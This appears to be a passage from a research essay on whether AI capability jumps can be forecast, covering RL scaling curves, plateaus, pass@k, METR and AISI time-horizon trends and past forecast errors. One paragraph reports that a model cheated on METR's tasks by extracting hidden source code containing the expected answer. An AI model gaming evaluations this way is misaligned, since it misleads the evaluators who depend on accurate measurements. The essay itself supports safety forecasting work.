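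Changes to the training data are harder to account for. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on evidence that models with the same loss have about the same abilities, whatever their size or design, but this holds only while the pretraining data stay the same. If the data change, a developer can't infer abilities from the loss in the same way. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that the methods used after pretraining can also shift performance substantially without any change in pretraining compute.

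Internal alarms have the same problem. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, the gap between the alarm and the new ability became 2.3 times as long. In separate grokking experiments, the monitor that had best avoided false alarms gave no warning after he changed the training method. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found in a simplified model that the time an induction head takes to appear grows with the square of the input's length.

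A developer can reduce the problem by fitting new curves to small models after each change. This is practical because small models take little compute to train. Lourie, Cho and colleagues estimate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million. But the change has to affect the small models too, so the new curves would miss a technique that only works above a certain size. The curves also stop at the end of pretraining, before most of the reinforcement learning that developers now add.

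## Experiments on reinforcement learning

In pretraining, a model can learn something from every token of text. In RL, it may write thousands of tokens and get back a single number for whether its final answer was right. This sparser feedback changes the shape of the learning curve and can leave a model stuck on a task for most of a training run before its success rate rises sharply.

### Training on answers that a program can check

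One of the best-documented cases is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by applying RL directly to a pretrained model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions in fields such as mathematics and coding. Each answer contains its reasoning and then a final result.
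2. A program checks each result against the known solution, or runs the code on a set of tests. A correct answer earns a reward. The model also earns a reward for using the required format.
3. For each answer, the program computes an "advantage", which is the answer's reward minus the average for its group of 16, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The updated model then gets new questions.

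If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and only the reward for correctness (1 or 0) is counted, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare correct answer is reinforced more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

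DeepSeek never showed R1-Zero examples of good reasoning during reinforcement learning. The model's answers still grew longer as training went on, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Scores and answer lengths both jump at step 8,200 of the curve, clearly because DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at that step from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. The old limit had presumably been holding back ability the model already had, which would make this a small capability overhang. A tester who kept the old limit could have missed the gain.

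### The S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how success grows with RL compute. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.) They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. The results fitted this curve:

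R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches. C_mid, the midpoint, is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B, the efficiency, determines how steeply the curve rises.

Their longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve they fitted to the first half, leaving out the first 1,500 hours, had a ceiling of 64.5%, an efficiency of 1.70 and a midpoint of about 10,900 GPU-hours. The second half followed it closely. These values imply the following progress:

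| GPU-hours | Share of the eventual gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,900 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

The forecast was accurate, but by 50,000 GPU-hours the model had already made 93% of its gain, so little was left to predict except the plateau. The steep part of the curve matters more for early warning. The model went from 21% to 80% of its gain in 20,000 GPU-hours. On the 80 chips that Khatri and colleagues give as their standard set-up, that is about ten days, which is about as long as METR takes to measure one model.

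A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse on the same data. It predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem when fitted from 1,500 GPU-hours onward, but put the ceiling at 74% when fitted from 5,000 onward. The S-curve gave 64.5% both times. The two formulas are nearly the same late in training, when the distance to the ceiling shrinks as a power of compute, much as pretraining loss approaches its floor. They differ earlier because a success rate can't fall below zero and often rises slowly at first.

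The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers raised it from 61% to 64.5%, but they also moved the midpoint from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300, so training with longer answers looked worse at first. A larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Some recipes broke down. The one modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers exceeded the length limit. A curve fitted to one recipe therefore predicts the results of another poorly.

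Even within one training recipe, it can be hard to tell whether a ceiling is near. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained one model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. Up to step 200, an S-curve and a straight line (plotted against the logarithm of compute) fitted the scores about equally well. When training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics model stayed closer to the straight line, while the other levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts held up well for mathematics but were much less reliable for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had tested only on problems of the same kind as the training data, which is the easiest case to forecast, whereas a developer worried about a dangerous ability is usually trying to forecast something it didn't train for.

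### What the gains cost

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimated how much compute RL needs for a given improvement. He used two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Giving the model 100 times as much compute to think when answering raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. In a later OpenAI chart that also covered its o3 model, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the score from 26% to 88%, which is roughly consistent with Ord's estimate.

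Ord then compared RL with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute than the last. Other researchers estimate that matching such a step by letting a model think longer takes about 1,000 times more compute per answer, or three factors of ten. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as longer thinking does, so a similar step would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

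Scaling up RL was still inexpensive at first because developers used so little of it. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, using ten times as much RL raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 and that other leading developers were close to it, so he expected cheap gains from RL scaling to end soon. The early low-cost increase, which developers could make only once, is one possible reason for the faster trend since reasoning models appeared.

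Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* objects that Ord had little data on RL scaling and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. It adds that RL can enable a model to do tasks it previously could not do with any amount of thinking time. The experiments by Khatri and colleagues support Epoch AI's point about efficiency, since changing the training recipe made a large difference at the same compute. Ord's figures are a reasonable estimate of the gains from more compute when the method stays the same, but they are a poor basis for assuming that progress will slow, because a better method can produce a jump in performance without more compute.

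### Long plateaus and sudden success

A model that almost never succeeds at a task has almost nothing to learn from. Suppose that it makes 64 attempts at each problem:

| Success rate per attempt | Problems with at least one success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 99.9% |

When the model's success rate is 1 in 10,000, only about one problem in 157 provides any signal, compared with nearly half at 1 in 100. Each success makes further successes more likely, and these provide more signal, so a success rate that has barely moved for a long time can rise quickly once it reaches about 1%.

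In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) produced this effect deliberately. They adapted an old computer game, Manufactoria, in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for it, so the solutions could not have been in any model's pretraining data. In one family of puzzles, the factory had to accept only tapes containing a certain sequence of colours. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each, and ordinary RL made no progress.

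The team then gave partial credit for about 100 steps, so a program that passed seven of ten tests would earn 0.7. The model began to learn, but it still solved almost no puzzles completely. When the team went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, or about 346,000 attempts. It then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. In a separate experiment on writing programs that simulate bouncing balls, the success rate jumped to about 70% near step 200.

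Sun and colleagues call this "grokking", after the delayed generalization seen in small networks. But the plateau has a different cause here, because the model was also failing the training problems. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theory of how ordinary RL updates can produce both the plateau and the jump.

Whether a model gets off the plateau depends heavily on what else it trains on. When Sun and colleagues replaced partial credit with practice on other puzzles, practice in matching colour patterns led to near-mastery of the target family. Puzzles of similar difficulty that treated colours as numbers did not help. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports a similar result on a search task that the starting model never solved. Several newer algorithms failed completely, but adding easier problems to the training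 data worked without changing the algorithm. A developer might therefore unlock an ability by accident when adding exercises for another purpose.

A tester could not have seen the jump coming from a normal number of attempts. METR usually makes six attempts at each task. If the success rate is 1 in 1,000, six attempts at each of 100 tasks have a 55% chance of producing no successes. With enough attempts, a tester could see the rate rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, even though both rates would look like zero on an ordinary graph. Making that many attempts is practical for short puzzles but hardly for tasks that take hours.

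Developers can get a signal with less extra compute, because they already generate huge numbers of attempts during training. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the share of training problems on which a model has at least one success. A rise in that share within one family of problems could be an early sign of a jump. Partial credit is another possible signal, but it can mislead. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, partial scores rose a little and then stalled, and the model never solved a puzzle.

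### New abilities or better use of old ones

A model that goes from failure to success under RL may have learned something new, or it may have become more consistent at something it could already do. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared models before and after RL in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another run, RL raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%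 but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

A made-up case with two problems shows how this can happen. Before RL, a model solves each problem on 2% of attempts, so its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@128 is about 92%. RL raises its success rate on one problem to 90% and lowers it to zero on the other. Pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@128 falls to 50%.

To check whether the original models had simply guessed the right answers, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes. For 24 of 25 very hard problems in one set, the original model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. They conclude that RL, as people then used it, mostly brought out existing ability, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions could add to it.

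If that were always true, a developer could get early warning by giving a model 256 attempts at each task before RL and treating the result as a rough upper limit on what RL could make reliable. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, that limit was more than 40 points above what the RL-trained models achieved in one attempt, so the developer would have had plenty of notice.

The puzzle experiment is a clear counterexample, because the model went from no successes in 128 attempts per puzzle to solving the whole family. It may still have had a slight ability beforehand. If the team tried each of its 100 test puzzles 128 times, zero successes would rule out an average success rate much above 1 in 4,000, but not a rate of 1 in 100,000. The difference hardly matters to a tester, who would have missed the ability either way.

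Cheng and colleagues found that RL most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, RL raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. In a comparison of solution methods on 240 questions, the RL-trained model used fewer methods per question, but 12.7% of its answers used a method that did not appear in the original model's 16 attempts. This is weak evidence of invention, since a method with a 5% chance of appearing in each attempt would be missing from all 16 about 44% of the time. Their mathematical model shows that RL can widen the range of problems a model solves within a fixed number of attempts merely by making rare methods more common.

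RL usually seems to amplify what a model can already do, which can include things it does too rarely for anyone to notice. Khatri and colleagues point to an earlier project, ProRL, in which much longer training than usual led a small model to new solution strategies. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more RL, or training in which a model acts over many steps, would change their result, so the limit they found may apply only to the methods of early 2025.

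### What spreads beyond the training subject

A sharp left turn would require RL in one field to raise ability in many others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found some transfer of this kind. Models trained with RL only on mathematics also improved in other fields, while models trained to imitate written mathematics solutions generally did not.

Later results are more mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved where the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training helped with coding but did not produce a general gain. R1-Zero was likewise excellent at mathematics and weak at general writing. On a benchmark of open-ended requests, it scored 24.7%, compared with 87.6% for DeepSeek-R1,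 which was also trained on general tasks and human preferences.

Sun and colleagues studied transfer within a single subject. After training on easy bouncing-ball programs, their model solved 50–75% of somewhat harder ones but under 10% of the hardest. It solved 60–70% of problems that combined skills it had practised separately, such as handling a moving container and handling gravity, up from almost none before RL. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as finding a starting position that makes the motion repeat exactly.

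The success with combinations is the most worrying of these results for testers, because a developer could train and test two harmless skills separately and never test what they make possible together. But none of the results resembles a simultaneous rise in ability across unrelated fields, and in several cases training on one subject made a model worse at others.

### Pretraining forecasts and longer tasks

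RL has some of the regularity of pretraining. With a fixed recipe, average success over a broad set of problems follows a smooth curve. But that average, like the pretraining loss, can hide jumps on individual problems. If 20 problems out of 1,000 go from never solved to always solved, the average rises by two percentage points, about as much as Khatri and colleagues allow for chance differences between the ceilings of repeated runs.

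RL forecasts, however, cover a much smaller increase in compute than pretraining forecasts. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, whereas the main RL forecasts here covered about a doubling. RL on checkable answers also has no equivalent of the pretraining loss, which keeps falling even while a model fails a task completely. Researchers therefore can't tell from a success rate of zero whether the model is close to learning the task.

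These studies mostly concern problems that a model solves in a single answer. Khatri and colleagues left RL on tasks with many rounds of action for future work, and DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. Longer tasks could make plateaus worse. Suppose a task has 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the task about once in 1,250 attempts, so 64 attempts have a 5% chance of including a success. If better pretraining raises the reliability of each step to 80%, the model succeeds about once in 87 attempts, and 64 attempts have a 52% chance of including a success. RL that was nearly useless on the old model could then work well on the new one. A developer that had not counted rare successes or measured individual steps would see a smooth improvement in pretraining, then a sudden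 gain from the same RL recipe.

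## Trends across model generations

Unlike the runs in a scaling experiment, each new generation of released models combines new data, a new training recipe, more compute and better supporting software, so the record of releases can't show which change produced a gain. It does show how fast ability has grown over calendar time with all these changes combined. On most measures that cover several years, ability has risen in a fairly straight line, except that the line changed slope in 2024, which many forecasters were slow to accept.

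### How METR fits a time horizon

The longest record comes from METR, whose time horizons go back to GPT-2 in 2019. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's logistic curve of success against task length as:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the time a task takes a human expert, and p is the model's probability of completing it. α reflects the model's overall ability, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

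Suppose a model has α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, with t in minutes. Its 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. Its predicted chance of success is 77% on a 32-minute task and 23% on an 8.5-hour task. Its 80% horizon is 26 minutes, about a fifth of the 50% horizon. If the next model has a higher α and the same β, both horizons grow by the same factor, which is consistent with METR's finding that the two follow very similar trends.

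METR then plots the horizons against the models' release dates. It fits the curves without using these dates, so, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the method does not force the points onto an exponential trend.

Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models, allowing a more flexible relationship between a task's length and its difficulty. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A small improvement in ability can produce a large increase in horizon between 2 and 30 minutes, the range that included both GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

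This doesn't explain away the long-run trend. Nguyen and Fithian also scored the models' ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the scores nearly matched METR's chart. But nobody knows how difficulty depends on length for tasks much longer than a day. If there is another flat stretch in that range, the measured horizon will rise sharply when models reach it, even if nothing unusual has happened to their abilities.

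### METR's doubling times

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR used 170 tasks and concluded that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. It published doubling times for both sets, with confidence intervals for three of the six:

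| Models | 170 tasks | 228 tasks | Growth per year at the newer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the first row of the newer column borrows the old estimates for them.

The measured trend depends heavily on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time of time horizons fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because METR changed its tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. A margin of three doublings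 gives a developer 16 months of lead time at the old rate, 13 at the new one, and fewer than nine at the rate since 2024.

Errors in the human times affect METR's time horizons more than their doubling time. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the slope of the trend would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

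### When the tasks run out

METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable because, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. Running a model more times on the same few tasks doesn't help much. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

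METR's estimates were already imprecise well below 16 hours. Its interval for Opus 4.5 ran from about 3 to 12 hours, a range of two doublings. For its successor, Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings. At 89 days per doubling, that is more than ten months of progress. A level shift of two doublings, which would have defeated the warning in the earlier worked example, could go undetected within that interval.

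Cheating makes time-horizon measurements less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and scored the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested on the same agent software. If a model cheats more than its predecessor, its measured horizon can rise with no gain in the skill METR meant to measure, and strict scoring of cheating can hide a real gain.

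On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a newer suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

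That is close to the old trend line. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Going from there to a 40-hour week takes 1.7 doublings, or a little over six months at the new rate. This is only a rough check because the two suites are different measures, but it shows no sign of a break at the point where the old tasks ran out.

Longer tasks may also be limited in what they can measure. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, argues in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, but a month of software work divides fairly well, and a project that takes years nearly always should be divided. If so, an AI that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might be able to keep projects of almost any size moving, with some copies managing and others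 doing the work. Cotra doubts that this would work fully, since dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months. But to the extent that it does, the time horizon, measured in hours of solo human work, would start to rise faster than exponentially, even though the underlying skill had improved no faster than before. A colleague of hers proposes measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need.

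### One bend, or a curve that keeps bending

METR's doubling time is shorter when measured from a later starting date. This could mean that the rate of progress changed once or that progress has been speeding up all along. A developer can plan around a new constant rate more easily than around one that is still changing.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful attempt to tell these apart. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. It fits eight candidate curves to each measure. The slowest is a single straight line, and the fastest is a hyperbola, which goes to infinity on a finite date. Another uses one straight line for reasoning models, which write out long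 chains of reasoning before answering, and a second for all other models.

A flexible curve always fits past data more closely than a stiff one, so Epoch AI scored the curves on data that hadn't been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the models released up to some date, measured the curve's prediction error over the next six months, then added one more model to the fitting data and repeated.

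The pair of straight lines did best overall on the ECI, the METR horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started above the old line (a level shift) and then improved two to three times as fast (a slope change). Consider a hypothetical index that had been gaining 8 points a year, where reasoning models arrive 4 points above the line and gain 20 points a year. After one year they would be 16 points above the old trend, 4 from the shift and 12 from the faster rate. After two years they would be 28 points above it, with only a seventh of that from the shift.

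Epoch AI could not determine the exact shape of the trend, because several curves that bend steadily upward predicted almost as well on any one measure. The data therefore can't rule out continuing acceleration. It is also unclear which feature of reasoning models caused the acceleration, because developers began to use much more RL, let models compute for longer on each answer, and trained them to reason in writing, all within a few months. More frequent model releases can look like faster progress, but Epoch AI ruled out this explanation by repeating the analysis with daily values interpolated between releases, and its broad conclusions held.

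A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best, with no acceleration. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a separate analysis, also fit one curve well to models from June 2023 to February 2026, though it relied on language models' guesses of how long the tasks take humans. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup developers have not been training models for. Epoch AI adds that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend.

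The exception matters because the three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Developers have worked especially hard on both fields, and both allow the automatic checks that RL relies on and that much other work lacks. The acceleration may therefore be specific to fields where RL works well, and may be weak evidence about progress elsewhere. Few benchmarks outside these fields can compare models several years apart, so slower progress there could easily go unmeasured.

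Even this much took a long time to establish. METR's March 2025 paper had raised the possibility of a speed-up, based on six data points. Epoch AI's test came out about a year and a half after the first reasoning models. At 89 days per doubling, that is time for six doublings, twice the margin in the worked example, so anyone who waited for proof of the slope change before adjusting the alarm would have acted much too late.

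### Cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tracks AI cyber capability, which is plainly dangerous. In the tasks in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI uses the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from the first reasoning models in late 2024. Two models it tested afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, went well beyond both trends, and AISI could not say whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. A government that expected danger after three more doublings would have thought it had two years under the November estimate, but only 14 months under the February one.

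The February figure does not depend on any single model, since leaving out any one of them gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The figure also roughly matches the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's 80% horizons over the same period. Commenters under *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, thought the 80% plot showed rapid gains from RL up to OpenAI's o3, followed by a return to the old, slower rate. A doubling time of 4.2 months looks too short for that, although a line starting in late 2024 also includes some of the rapid gains they had in mind.

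AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which keeps old and new models comparable. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. The cap also understates what these models can do. In AISI's larger simulated attacks, models get up to 100 million tokens and would probably still improve with more. Newer models benefit most from the extra tokens, so the cap probably also makes progress look slower than it is.

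AISI is also running out of tasks long enough to test the best models, so it can't tell how sharply their reliability would fall on longer ones. Only six tasks take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI timed people on just over a third of the whole set.

### Whether fields advance together

Cyber and software tasks are closely related, so it isn't surprising that ability in both has grown at about the same rate. The sharp left turn needs a broader pattern, in which ability in unrelated fields jumps at the same time, as optional claim 1a predicts.

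METR has estimated horizons in other fields and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. It expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in one field is 100 times that in another, and both double every four months, the weaker field will reach the stronger field's current level in about 27 months. As long as that pattern holds, progress in the leading field gives early warning of progress in the others. This would no longer work if the lagging fields suddenly caught up, but METR's cross-field results show no sign of that so far.

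However, a time horizon is not always a sensible measure. Nguyen and Fithian mention earlier work in which the time a task takes humans did not predict well whether an AI could do it, both for understanding video and for a broad range of economically relevant work. In these areas, a doubling of the horizon may mean very little.

In tests of work without a clear right answer, models perform much worse than their benchmark scores suggest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests from METR's November update. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real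 tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on work inside the companies with METR-style horizons inferred from ECI scores. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam thinks this gap is large enough to discredit the usual charts. He also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply.

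METR has said from the start that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that models do worse on messy tasks, so a difference in level alone would be expected. The slower growth is more interesting because it would mean that ability on messy work is falling further behind. But four months is a short period, and the comparison is between a measured figure and an inferred one. Staff may also hand over harder jobs as the models improve, which would hold down the internal horizon.

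All this is evidence against a simultaneous jump in every field so far, but it offers little reassurance about particular dangers. Breaking into a computer network has a checkable result, so it belongs with the fields that are improving quickly. A single index can also hide uneven progress, because the ECI will rise steadily if scores on half of its benchmarks improve quickly and scores on the other half barely change.

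### The record of forecasts

Forecasts made in advance are a better test of a trend's usefulness than a line fitted to old results, and over the past two years most of them were too low. If a forecaster assumed the wrong slope, the error grows every month, whereas an error caused by a jump in capability appears at once and then stays about the same size.

Cotra's forecast is the clearest case. On 14 January 2026, she predicted the longest 50% time horizon any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Opus 4.5 then led with about five hours. The long-run rate of growth implied a little under 20 hours by December, but recent progress might have been faster, so she set her median at 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. She withdrew the forecast on 5 March in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. METR had measured Opus 4.6, released two and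 a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours, and she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

She may seem to have been unprepared for a jump. The table starts from METR's estimate of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 and extends it using each of the three doubling times METR published in January.

| Doubling time | Expected when Opus 4.6 came out | Expected at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
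| 196 days (since 2019) | 7 hours | 22 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 8 hours | 43 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 10 hours | 116 hours |

Cotra's January median is close to the first row and her March estimate is close to the last, so nearly all of the revision comes from changing the slope. Opus 4.6 was about 25% above even the fastest line, equivalent to about a month of progress. The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours covers every figure in the middle column, so the measurement is too imprecise to tell whether there was a small jump.

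Cotra based her new estimate on more than one noisy measurement. METR's set had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Given that result, she thought it implausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new estimate has held up reasonably well so far. If time horizons double every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, they will reach about 100 hours at the end of December. On METR's new suite, recent models already have a time horizon of a working week, which is at the top of her original range.

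The writer Benjamin Todd did the same exercise for a wider set of forecasts. As Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, tells it, superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. These are some of the forecasts he scores, all for the end of 2026:

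| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR 80% horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

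Todd attributes his forecasting error mostly to the slope of the trend. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old rate and the new one. If the old rate is a doubling every 7 months and the new one a doubling every 3.5, then over 16 months, roughly the distance from August 2025 to the end of 2026, the new rate multiplies a horizon by 24 and the halfway rate by 11. Splitting the difference was reasonable given the uncertainty, but the result was still too low by more than a factor of two, even without a sudden jump in capability.

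Todd also misread the scale. On a benchmark scored in percent, steady progress looks slow near the bottom, fast in the middle and slow again near the top. Going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as more like a step from 10% to 12%. The rise on FrontierMath from 40% to 94% in nine months is less strange when measured in odds. The odds of solving a problem grew by a factor of about 23, which would also take a score from 4% to nearly 50%. A forecaster who extends percentages along a straight line will see jumps even when the underlying ability has grown at a constant rate.

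Research mathematics is the hardest case to explain this way. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an important open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

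No rate of progress that anyone was considering in 2024 would have shortened 30 years to less than two. Part of the problem was that AI had solved almost no such problems before, so nobody had a trend to extend. Todd expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those on FrontierMath, and making real discoveries. He underestimated how far the ability would carry over, and this is the closest example in the record to the surprise that Soares describes. But the surprise was limited to mathematics, and FrontierMath scores had given some warning by rising steeply for at least nine months, though forecasters who had those scores doubted what they meant.

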